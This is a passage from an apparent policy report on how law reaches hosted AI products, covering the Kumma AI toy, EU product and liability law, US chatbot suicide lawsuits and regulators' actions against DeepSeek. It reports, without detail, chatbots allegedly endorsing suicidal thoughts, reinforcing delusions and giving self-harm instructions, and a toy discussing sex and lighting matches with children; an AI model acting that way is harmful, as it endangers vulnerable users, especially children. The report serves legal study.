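Kumma could pass every one of these tests and still hold the conversations PIRG recorded, because the model, the instructions that steer it and most of the filters are on servers. FoloToy said it had deployed new safety rules through its "cloud-based system", so it did not need to collect the bears it had already sold. Even a bear left untouched in a laboratory since early November could have answered differently in December.

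Talking toys that relied on remote servers were already common before generative AI. Mattel's Hello Barbie, a doll from 2015, sent children's speech to the company's servers, where software chose a reply from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. An inspector with the script could have read everything the doll might say, which isn't possible with Kumma because its language model generates replies without a script.

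The toy also cannot work without the server. Embodied, which made an $800 children's robot called Moxie, went out of business in 2024, and parents had to explain to their children that the robot would no longer talk, even though its hardware was intact.

### When a server counts as part of the product

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) tries to deal with the device and the server together. It sets security requirements for a "product with digital elements", which it defines as a software or hardware product and "its remote data processing solutions". Remote processing falls under this definition if the software was designed and developed by the manufacturer or under its responsibility, and if the product could not perform one of its functions without the processing.

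Suppose a company sells a talking bear in France. The bear records a child's question and sends it to software that the company wrote and runs on its own server, which returns a spoken answer. Because the company wrote the software and the bear cannot talk without it, the company must secure the server software as well as the chip in the bear. The Act also requires a stricter assessment of connected toys before they are sold.

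If the company dropped the bear and offered the same character, voice and model only on a website, a child could have the same conversation, but the Act would not apply, because the company would supply no product for the server to support. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains the European Commission's non-binding guidance of 27 July 2026. Under this guidance, software is a product only if the user receives it, by download or otherwise, and operates it on their own side. Software that runs remotely generally falls outside the Act. A separate EU directive on network security applies to cloud services, mainly those of medium-sized and large companies.

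If the company instead offers the character as a phone app, the Act applies again, because the app is software that the user downloads. The server the app needs counts as remote data processing. The law treats the app and the website differently even if the child notices no difference.

Kumma is a harder case than the imaginary bear because FoloToy did not develop GPT-4o. The Act's preamble excludes cloud services "designed and developed outside the responsibility of a manufacturer", which probably describes a general model that a toymaker rents through an API. The Act would then cover FoloToy's own server software but not the model that generated Kumma's replies.

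Other EU laws define the boundaries of a product differently. Gauci's *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* discusses the Data Act, which gives users rights over data from connected products. The Act also covers a "related service" that a product needs for one of its functions, even if a third party provides it. A rented model could therefore count as part of the bear's data arrangements under the Data Act, even where another law treats the model as separate from the bear.

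Since 11 September 2026 the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. Most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027. These duties concern security, so a bear that meets them may still talk to a child about sex. An update makes the toy a new product only if it changes the intended purpose, significantly alters the security risk or affects compliance with the Act's requirements, so even a complete change of model need not trigger a new assessment.

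The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation, adopted in November 2025, comes closer to addressing the problem PIRG found. Its general safety requirement counts psychological and mental health as part of children's health. Before selling a digitally connected toy, the manufacturer must assess any relevant risks to mental health, as well as chemical, mechanical and electrical risks. The regulation has few AI rules of its own and leaves AI mainly to the EU AI Act.

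The regulation replaces a 2009 directive and applies from 1 August 2030, a long wait given that an AI toy's model can change in a fortnight. It is also unclear what a laboratory should measure. Lead has an accepted limit, but as Murray and colleagues point out, it is too early for long-term studies of how chatbots affect children. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) recommends against AI toys for children aged five and under, partly because the toys encourage emotional attachment. A manufacturer could conclude from the same limited evidence that the risk is acceptable.

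### Washington and the states

On 15 January 2026 three American senators wrote to the CPSC about AI in toys. Its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, replied on 13 February and repeated his answer to toymakers three days later. In *Keynote Remarks at Toy Fair*, Feldman (2026) said that the CPSC "is not a content regulator" and has no authority over mental, emotional or psychological harm. He said that its injury data had shown no case of a child hurt because a toy contained AI, and that the agency would act under its existing powers if AI made a toy physically dangerous.

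Kumma is plainly a toy, so this classification gap differs from the kind found in medicine. On Feldman's reading, the gap arises because the law does not cover the harm.

That reading can be awkward to apply to the match-lighting answer. A burn is a physical injury, but Feldman also excluded physical harm that a product's "physical characteristics or operation" did not proximately cause. A toymaker could argue that the child's decision to strike a match caused the burn. The child's parents could answer that the bear operates by talking. They might also sue, although courts disagree about when software counts as a product in such suits.

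The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has broader powers over what companies say and do. In September 2025 it ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report on how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers. It did so under section 6(b) of its founding statute, which lets it collect information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In a letter of 12 March 2026, senators supported that inquiry and urged the FTC to use its full authority against unfair or deceptive practices by companies that sell AI toys (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, 2026) names Mattel, which had announced a partnership with OpenAI, among the companies the senators wanted investigated.

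The U.S. Senate bill *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026* (2026) would require the FTC and the CPSC to submit a joint action plan within two years of enactment. Preparing the plan would at least make the two agencies settle who is responsible for what, but they would still be some way from issuing a rule.

Maryland legislators proposed a much stricter bill on 12 February 2026. According to Retail & Consumer Products Law's *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026), it would require manufacturers to assess an AI toy's safety for children before selling it in the state. It would ban the toy from producing sexual, violent or emotionally manipulative content and require a safe mode that starts automatically after harmful or unfamiliar input. Manufacturers could not market the toy as an emotional companion. Violations could cost up to $50,000 each and lead to a mandatory recall.

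The bill also provides for a panel in the attorney general's office to audit toys independently, which could catch changes a maker introduces after the first assessment. But the bill covers only devices, so it apparently would not apply to a website with the same character. The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to such a website either.

The Toy Association's *AI in Toys* (2026) counted more than 100 AI bills in over 30 states between December and 24 March 2026, many of which could affect children's devices. Two of them, in California and New York, dealt specifically with AI toys. Those two and the Maryland bill were still proposals that March.

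### Does a physical body put AI out of reach?

Two months before the Kumma report, Steinberg (2025) argued in *AI Is Moving Into Physical Products, And Out of Regulatory Reach* that the more physical AI becomes, the less existing rules cover it, which reverses the usual claim about products and internet services. American law regulates products for physical safety, services for speech and data, and apps through the platforms that distribute them. An AI toy is all three, and no agency oversees the whole toy. The CPSC checks for physical hazards such as sharp edges, and the FTC punishes deception but sets no standards for how a toy should behave. The federal children's privacy law, COPPA, protects a child's data but does not regulate what a toy says to the child.

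In a speech five months later, Feldman confirmed the point about the CPSC almost word for word. Steinberg is also right that putting a model into a toy can bring it to people the model's developer tries to exclude. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, but the toys PIRG studied were for children as young as three.

But Steinberg's examples don't show that putting a chatbot in a toy removes any legal oversight. The CPSC has no authority over the mood or morals of a chatbot on a website either, and the FTC and COPPA can apply to both. The toy adds rules about lead, batteries and labels, and in Europe it brings the maker's server under a security law that would not cover the website. Physical form also added oversight in one of Steinberg's own cases, a talking doll called My Friend Cayla. Germany could ban the doll as an "illegal espionage apparatus" because the concealed microphone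 was in an object that people could sell and own.

Steinberg uses Cayla to argue that regulators acted too late, after connected toys had already spread, and that part of the argument is persuasive. Parents may also trust a toy more than a website because they assume somebody has checked it. The checks that existed for Kumma did not cover its conversations.

The seller also affects how much a toy's physical form helps a regulator. Mattel is based in California and sells through large shops, so an American agency with the right powers could quickly stop sales of a talking Barbie. Kumma went by parcel from China to people who ordered it on FoloToy's website. Since 8 July 2026 importers have had to file safety certificates electronically before goods arrive, which should help customs officers choose which parcels to open. The certificates cover whether a toy meets the physical safety rules,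 but they don't identify the model that will answer the child.

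## Liability for harm: when hosted AI counts as a product

People harmed by an AI system can sue for compensation without waiting for a regulator to act. Their chances of winning depend partly on whether the court treats the system as a product or a service.

If a new toaster catches fire because of bad wiring, the owner has to prove that the toaster was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Liability for defective products is strict, meaning it doesn't depend on fault, so the maker can't escape it by showing that it tested the toaster carefully. If an electrician's repair causes the fire, the owner usually also has to prove fault, by showing that a competent electrician would have done the job differently. In *Is Artificial Intelligence a product or a service?*, Prifti traces the difference to mass production. Liability for manufactured goods depends on the result because a factory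 can make thousands of identical items, while liability for skilled work depends on how it was done because such work varies from one person to the next.

Fault would be especially hard to prove against the provider of a hosted chatbot, because most of the evidence about how the company trained and tested the model is on the company's own computers.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The Union corrected the wording in May 2026 because the original phrase, "after 9 December", would have left products first sold on that day under neither law.

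The directive defines software as a product. According to its preamble, this applies whether users keep the software on a device, reach it through the cloud or subscribe to it as a service, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A chatbot available only on a website is therefore a product when somebody claims compensation, although it generally falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

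The directive does not apply to "services as such". But if a product needs a digital service for one of its functions, and the manufacturer supplies that service or has agreed to its use, the service counts as a component. A toymaker such as FoloToy would be liable for a defect in the rented model that makes its bear talk, and the company that supplied the model might be liable too.

Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a small language model as a hobby is not liable under the directive if the model causes harm, but a company that builds it into a paid chatbot is liable for its defects. Supplying software in exchange for personal data normally counts as commercial, so a free-to-use chatbot can still fall under the directive.

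Information, on the other hand, is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice took this view in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. The maker of a chatbot that gave the same advice would surely cite this case. The injured user could reply that the advice came from running a program and that, according to the directive's preamble, software can cause damage "through its execution". The directive doesn't settle who would be right.

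Only individuals can claim under the directive, which covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data not used for work. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not qualify by themselves.

### Proving that a chatbot was defective

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must take account of foreseeable use, including some careless use and the way children behave, and of the product's ability to keep learning. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe, so a chatbot company could not protect itself just by telling users to consult a doctor. Terms of use cannot exclude liability to an injured person.

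Makers of physical goods can often avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they supplied the goods. They lose this defence if they still control the product's software and the defect comes from that software, an update to it or the lack of an update needed for safety. The provider of a hosted model controls it for as long as the service runs, so the defence is of little use.

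As under the Cyber Resilience Act, an update can change a product so much that the law treats it as a new one. The old law still governs chatbots that were available in Europe before 9 December 2026, unless an update makes them new products. Their providers will probably argue that a later version is the same product with an update they foresaw in their risk assessment. Claimants will want to show that the update was an unforeseen change that made the chatbot more dangerous.

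The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim looks plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include test results or conversation logs. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

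A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product, a defence that could matter a good deal for AI. In a review of national laws updated in August 2026, the law firm Covington (2025) found that Germany and eight other states were keeping this defence, while Finland's draft left it out. The provider of a hosted model still controls it after launch. If researchers described a fault a month later and the provider left the model running, the provider would have trouble claiming that the fault was undiscoverable.

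Member states must write the directive into national law, and until a state does so, a claimant there generally cannot rely on it against a company. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states that had finished by late summer: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) adds Slovakia. The German parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, press release, 2026), and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's rules for apps and AI systems take effect on 9 December. At least five of the 27 states had therefore passed their laws by early December. Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania still had only drafts in late November, and Reed Smith had found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

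### A claim against a provider with nobody in Europe

In a hypothetical case, a California company with no office, staff or money in the EU launches a hosted chatbot in 2027. A woman in Zagreb asks it how to remove limescale and mixes two cleaning products on its advice, and the gas damages her lungs. We assume that the Croatian court rejects the comparison with the newspaper and finds the chatbot defective.

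She can sue the company as the manufacturer, and the Croatian court can probably hear the case because she was injured there. But if the company ignores the judgment, she will have to ask an American court to enforce it, because the company has no assets in Croatia to seize.

When a manufacturer is outside the Union, the directive also makes the importer liable, meaning whoever places the foreign product on the Union market. Someone injured by an imported toaster can therefore sue the importer. The chatbot company, however, placed its product on the Union market itself by opening its website to Europeans, so the injured user has no separate importer to sue. If a Croatian firm had sold the chatbot under its own brand, she could sue that firm as a manufacturer and collect damages from it.

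She could also sue the company's authorised representative, if it had appointed one, though a representative may be a small office with few assets. If there is neither an importer nor a representative, the next possible defendant is a fulfilment service provider, a firm that handles at least two of the tasks of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching a product. Delivering a chatbot's answers involves none of these tasks, and a data centre in Frankfurt that rented the company a server would not fit the definition.

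She has a better chance of recovering compensation from the company's suppliers. If the company rented its model from a developer in Paris, she could sue that developer for supplying a defective component and enforce a Croatian judgment against its assets in France. The developer could avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the design of the chatbot or in the company's instructions.

If she used a phone app instead of the website, she might seek compensation from the app store. A distributor becomes liable if she asks it to identify a responsible business in the Union, or the distributor that supplied it, and it fails to do so within a month. The same rule applies to an online marketplace only if the way it presents the product would lead an average consumer to believe that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, provides it. Apple and Google have plenty of money in Europe,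 but they would probably argue that they only connect developers with users.

If nobody on the list can pay, a member state may compensate her through a special scheme. It doesn't have to create one, and Slovakia, for example, has not.

The directive therefore establishes that hosted AI can be a product, but leaves much of the problem of enforcement unsolved. Its substitute defendants are useful mainly for goods that somebody in Europe has to receive, store or sell. The woman in Zagreb may end up suing where the company is based. A Canadian mother did this when she sued OpenAI in California over her daughter's suicide, as Law360 reports in *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. In an American court, the woman in Zagreb would have to argue again about whether a chatbot is a product.

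### What American courts have decided

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts have traditionally treated software as a service. The best-known chatbot ruling to depart from this view is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from May 2025. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, partly by arguing that it provided a service.

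Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* lists default settings, reinforcement loops and missing safeguards among the design features at issue. The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group involved in the case, stresses that the claims against Google and the company's two founders also survived.

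The ruling came at a stage when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the court did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the boy's death. It also left open whether the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Other courts don't have to follow the decision. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court will review it in this case.

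Judge Conway's distinction resembles the European one between software and information, and it is just as hard to apply to a language model, because much of the work of designing one goes into changing what it writes. If a chatbot's reply encourages a suicidal teenager, the family can blame a missing safeguard, and the company can argue that the words of the reply caused the harm.

The parents of Adam Raine, who killed himself at 16 after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges strict product liability for defective design and failure to warn, and negligence on the same two grounds. The negligence claims could continue even if the court decided ChatGPT was not a product. *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology* (Booth, 2025) reports OpenAI's response that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that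 it did not cause his death. In Europe, OpenAI would also have to show that such misuse was not reasonably foreseeable, or that Adam was himself at fault.

In February 2026 the court brought this case and eleven others together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). That name is not a finding that ChatGPT is a product. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The proceedings have moved slowly. The judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

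Another court could reach the question first. In April a federal judge refused to pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In October four more people sued in San Francisco, and eight state attorneys general filed their own suits. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe. The states can pursue that accusation whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

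A plaintiff who persuades a court to apply product law may still lose on other grounds. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written by defence lawyers, describes a federal case in New York about a platform's allegedly addictive design. The court dismissed the addiction claims because New York product law requires a physical injury.

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America took a different approach when it sued OpenAI in Illinois on 4 March 2026. The case concerns someone who used ChatGPT to litigate without a lawyer. The insurer accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract, abusing the legal process and practising law without a licence. It notes in its complaint that ChatGPT can pass the bar exam but that Illinois has never admitted it as a lawyer.

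Nippon has good reason to describe ChatGPT as a professional service, because the company's loss is the cost of unwanted litigation, and American product liability law generally does not compensate purely financial loss. The European directive would not help either, since only individuals can claim under it. But for Nippon's argument to succeed, a court would have to accept that a software company practises law when a customer uses its chatbot to draft a court filing. The case was still in early stages in April.

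Congress could settle the question nationwide. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. It would also require foreign developers to appoint a US agent to receive legal papers. That would make it easier to start a case, but unlike an importer under the European directive, the agent would not have to pay damages. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Congress has not passed it.

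### Is a hosted model more like a service?

Some lawyers think the EU chose the wrong category. Prifti, writing while the directive was still a proposal, argued that the quality of an AI system depends heavily on the skill of the people who build and test it, as the quality of an operation depends on the surgeon. Strict liability may fit AI better once the methods for building and testing it become more standardised. Petruta Pirvan, in an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that results depend on who uses a system, with what data and in what setting. If a hospital uses a sound diagnostic model on patients it wasn't designed for, the obvious question is whether the hospital was careless.

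The directive's preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This is a convincing reply to the argument from unpredictability for hosted models, because a chatbot provider serves millions of people with one model that it can study and correct, whereas a surgeon treats one patient at a time. If unpredictability were a reason for lighter liability, the companies with the least predictable systems would benefit most. Prifti's point about skill would also apply to carmakers, who are strictly liable for defects even though designing a car takes skill.

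Even under strict liability, the claimant has to show that the chatbot was defective. In a dispute about design, this often means asking whether the company could reasonably have made it safer, which is close to asking whether the company was at fault.

Pirvan's example of the careless user is harder to answer because the directive covers defective products, not negligent use of sound ones. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have given claimants better access to evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, a rebuttable presumption of causation. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025. A patient harmed by a hospital's careless use of a sound model must therefore rely on national law, which varies by member state.

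## DeepSeek: the same model as a hosted app and as a downloadable file

The devices, toys and chatbots in the earlier cases differ in many ways besides where their software runs, which makes the effect of that difference hard to isolate. DeepSeek, a company founded in Hangzhou in 2023, allows a closer comparison. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through a problem before answering, both as a free chatbot and as a file of weights that anyone may download. The chatbot sends users' questions to servers in China, while people who run the downloaded model can keep their questions on a machine they control.

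Several privacy regulators tried to stop or change DeepSeek's hosted chatbot, whose provider had no office in their countries. The results varied widely.

### Italy's order

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante privacy, wrote to the two DeepSeek companies that run the service. According to a press release, Garante privacy's *IA* (2025), the authority asked which personal data they collected, where it came from, what they used it for, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. It also asked what information they used to train the model and, if that included personal data copied from the web, how they informed the people concerned, including those who had never used the chatbot. The companies had 20 days to answer.

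They answered the next day. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order that followed, summarises their reply. They said DeepSeek had not entered the Italian market, did not plan to, and had removed its app from the Italian app stores. They also claimed that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, did not apply to it.

The GDPR applies to a company outside the Union that offers a service, even a free one, to people inside it. On 30 January, officials confirmed that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still opened in Italy and people with accounts could log in. New registrations were limited only because of "large-scale malicious attacks" on DeepSeek, according to a notice on the site.

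The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was unquestionably offering its service to people in Italy. Its reasoning on this point is weak because, according to the GDPR's preamble, the fact that a website is accessible in the Union is not enough to show that its owner intends to serve people there. The Berlin authorities later made a better case by pointing out that DeepSeek's app had a German description and worked in German.

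The same day, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. The order amounted to a ban, because a chatbot can hardly answer people without processing what they type. The Garante found that the privacy policy was available only in English and didn't give a legal basis for each use of the data. It also found that storing data in China breached the GDPR's security rules and that DeepSeek had not appointed a representative in the EU. Disobeying such an order can bring a fine and criminal penalties.

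Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that Italians could still use DeepSeek's website and any copy of the app they had already installed. The Garante had written to an association of internet access providers, which did not include the largest ones, to tell them about the breach. It didn't ask them to block the site, because it had no legal power to do so. Italian law lets authorities demand blocking for pirated material and illegal betting, but not for breaches of privacy. Governments in Southeast Asia later had internet providers block the chatbot Grok.

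This was an enforcement gap, because the Garante had decided that its rules applied but DeepSeek had no staff or offices in Italy. The order was still in force at the end of January 2026, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later*, a survey of regulators' responses (Christakis and Raj, 2026).

### A warning label in Italian

Another Italian authority had more success with DeepSeek. In April 2025 the AGCM (Italian Competition Authority), which enforces competition and consumer law, began investigating whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot sometimes makes things up. DeepSeek asked to see the case file, attended a hearing in September and offered commitments. On 16 December the AGCM made them binding without finding a breach (AGCM, 2025). DeepSeek promised a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box, terms of use in Italian, and technical work to reduce false answers.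 The AGCM can fine it up to €10 million if it breaks these promises. In April 2026 the AGCM announced that the warnings were in place (Italian Competition Authority, 2026).

The two proceedings were hard to reconcile, because one authority had told DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data while the other was negotiating the wording of a notice for Italian users. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the privacy order, the chatbot still replied when AGCM officials typed "Ciao, come stai?" to gather evidence. DeepSeek also promised to show its Italian terms to anyone with an Italian internet address, which suggests it could also block those addresses.

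The officials were greeting the chatbot because two regulators disagreed about how to classify it. Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, had argued that DeepSeek worked as a search engine and therefore fell under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, which AGCOM enforces. The AGCM disagreed, noting that Google answered the same greeting with results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was. Web search was an optional function of DeepSeek, and the AGCM doubted that a chatbot offered by itself was an intermediary at all.

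DeepSeek had little Italian revenue to protect, because its chatbot was free and it ran no advertising campaigns in Italy. It probably cooperated with the AGCM anyway because a warning label costs almost nothing. The privacy order, by contrast, would have required it either to leave Italy or to change how it handled data.

### ChatGPT's return in 2023

The Garante had got a better response from OpenAI. In March 2023 it imposed a temporary ban on ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI told people too little about its use of their data, had no valid legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages properly. OpenAI closed the service to users in Italy, then expanded its privacy notices and let people keep their data out of training. The Garante lifted the ban within weeks. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for the earlier breaches, and OpenAI appealed.

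Christakis and Raj conclude that AI companies are better off cooperating early, and call DeepSeek's claim that EU law did not apply to it "strategically catastrophic". Their conclusion is doubtful in Italy's case, where OpenAI cooperated and received a large fine, while DeepSeek refused and was still answering Italians' questions at the end of 2025. OpenAI had more to lose, since it wanted paying customers across Europe. It also had far more money for lawyers than DeepSeek, which reportedly employed fewer than 200 people when it released R1.

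OpenAI's changes also left part of the original complaint unresolved. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* that the Garante had objected to the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Some of that data may have remained in the model after OpenAI changed the service.

### South Korea's suspension

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission sent its first questions to DeepSeek by email because the company had no representative in the country. The commission found that DeepSeek was sending the full text of users' prompts to Volcano, a cloud platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, without telling users or asking for their consent. DeepSeek admitted that it had not taken Korean law into account when it launched worldwide.

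On 15 February 2025 DeepSeek withdrew its app from South Korean app stores. Two days later the authorities announced that it would be unavailable there while they reviewed it (Fortune, *China's DeepSeek is no longer on South Korea's app stores*, 2025). People who already had the app could keep using it. Nam Seok, an official at the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), later said that DeepSeek had stopped new downloads voluntarily (Asia Business Daily, *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*).

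The commission published its findings on 24 April. It told DeepSeek to have the prompts it had sent to Volcano destroyed, to establish a legal basis for sending data abroad and to publish its privacy policy in Korean. DeepSeek had already stopped sending prompts to Volcano, added an age check and let users keep their prompts out of training.

The app returned to the Korean stores on 28 April with a revised privacy policy, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial. The commission was apparently pleased with the outcome. The commission issued a finding on the case in November 2025, during the final round of a competition for good administration, according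 to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*.

DeepSeek cooperated with the regulator in Korea but not in Italy. Christakis and Raj suggest that the Korean market may have mattered more to it than any single European one, and they point to the Korean commission's tough record, which includes ordering a company to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. The regulators' demands also differed. The Korean commission let existing users keep using the service while DeepSeek fixed it, and none of its main demands required DeepSeek to move its servers out of China. Two days after sending its first questions, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data.

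### Berlin's request to Apple and Google

The Berlin data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, made a demand that was harder to meet, because a better privacy notice would not satisfy it. On 6 May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to stop sending Germans' data to China, to satisfy the GDPR's conditions for such transfers, or to withdraw its apps from the German stores. The conditions required DeepSeek to show that the data was as well protected in China as in the Union. According to the press release of the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025), DeepSeek provided no convincing evidence of this, and Chinese authorities have extensive rights to see data held by Chinese companies.

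On 21 May, Greece's data-protection authority demanded that DeepSeek appoint a representative in the Union, and within a week DeepSeek named Prighter, a firm in Vienna. Christakis and Raj call the requirement a powerful lever because the breach is easy to prove and the remedy is specific. The appointment gave regulators an address to write to, but it did not get Berlin what it wanted.

On 27 June Kamp reported the app as illegal content to the Apple and Google companies that run the app stores in Europe. The DSA lets anyone send an online platform such a notice, and the platform must then review it and decide what to do. Neither company removed the app, and it was still available in their German stores in January 2026.

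Christakis, who has written separately about the Berlin case, thinks Kamp relied on the wrong part of the GDPR. Under guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities, a user in Berlin who types a question directly into a Chinese company's chatbot is not legally making a "transfer", so the rules on transfers don't apply. The general duty to keep data secure, which the Garante had relied on, still applies. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* raises another problem, which is that such notices leave Apple and Google to judge complicated privacy disputes. An app might then be illegal in one member state and acceptable in another.

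App stores are a plausible place to enforce the law because Apple and Google have offices and money in Europe and cannot ignore a binding order. A notice, however, is only a request. In Italy and Korea, DeepSeek withdrew the app itself. Even a binding order to the stores would not block DeepSeek's website.

### Devices that governments own

Governments found it much easier to restrict DeepSeek on their own computers. The US Navy told its members on 24 January 2025 not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity". Four days later the Pentagon began blocking the service on its unclassified network, after finding that staff had been using it for about two days. NASA, several American states, Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic also imposed bans. A bill in the US Congress to remove DeepSeek from all federal devices had not passed by January 2026.

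Governments could enforce these bans without DeepSeek's cooperation. A government can decide what its employees install, and its technicians can block a website on its own network without a new law. But such a ban protects only the government's own data. A civil servant in Brussels can still open the chatbot at home on a private phone.

Most of the bans concerned the chatbot, but some also covered the downloadable file. In August 2025 the University of Idaho applied US Department of Energy requirements by banning DeepSeek's products, including "downloadable 'open weights' AI models", on devices the department owned. Luxembourg's data-protection authority had already advised people not to install the model's files on their systems.

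### The file

It is hard to say how much all this reduced the use of DeepSeek. Christakis and Raj find no discernible effect worldwide. They cite an American government evaluation which found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, rose by 960 per cent in the nine months after R1's release. But the privacy orders covered only the hosted service, not downloads of the file, and some people might even have downloaded it to avoid Chinese servers.

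Microsoft researchers estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus and 43 per cent in Russia, and found little use of it in Europe and North America. Regulation may have contributed to the difference, but DeepSeek also had less competition in those three countries because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there.

If a law firm in Milan downloads R1 and runs it on a server in its own office, its clients' letters don't go to China. This removes Berlin's main objection and the Garante's complaint about where DeepSeek stores the data. If the firm mishandles the letters, the Garante can inspect the server, order the firm to stop, and collect a fine.

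If a cloud company in Frankfurt runs R1 for paying customers, the model is still a hosted service, but German officials can visit the provider. India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, similarly suggested that DeepSeek's model could run on Indian servers after security checks. DeepSeek's chatbot was hard to regulate because its provider was abroad and had little reason to obey, not simply because it was hosted.

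The file is also easier to examine. DeepSeek told Korean investigators that it had never collected users' typing patterns, although its privacy policy said it did. An outsider can hardly verify such a statement about a server in China. But an inspector with the weights can run the model on a machine disconnected from the internet, ask it thousands of questions, and record any attempt by the program that runs it to send data out.

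Such tests have limits. Nobody can read a model's weights as a programmer reads source code, so testers might miss a harmful response to some rare phrase. The firm in Milan may also have altered the model or given it different instructions, so tests of the original are less informative about what the firm's clients receive. Personal data that DeepSeek used in training may also remain in the weights wherever they run, the problem Sun and colleagues identified with ChatGPT.

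If the tests revealed a serious problem, such as reliable instructions for making a poison, DeepSeek could correct its chatbot overnight for every user. It could also publish a corrected file, but it could not make anyone replace the old one. R1's licence allows people to copy, change and share the model, so a government that had the original download page removed would still have to find other copies and altered versions. It could order businesses in its territory to stop using R1, but it would not know which private individuals had the file. The GDPR is little help with private individuals, since it does not cover purely personal activities at home.

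Recalls of physical goods are also incomplete, but a factory makes a limited number of toys, and the owner of a dangerous toy cannot copy it. South Korea could demand the destruction of the prompts sent to Volcano because it knew which company had received them, but nobody keeps a list of who has copies of R1.

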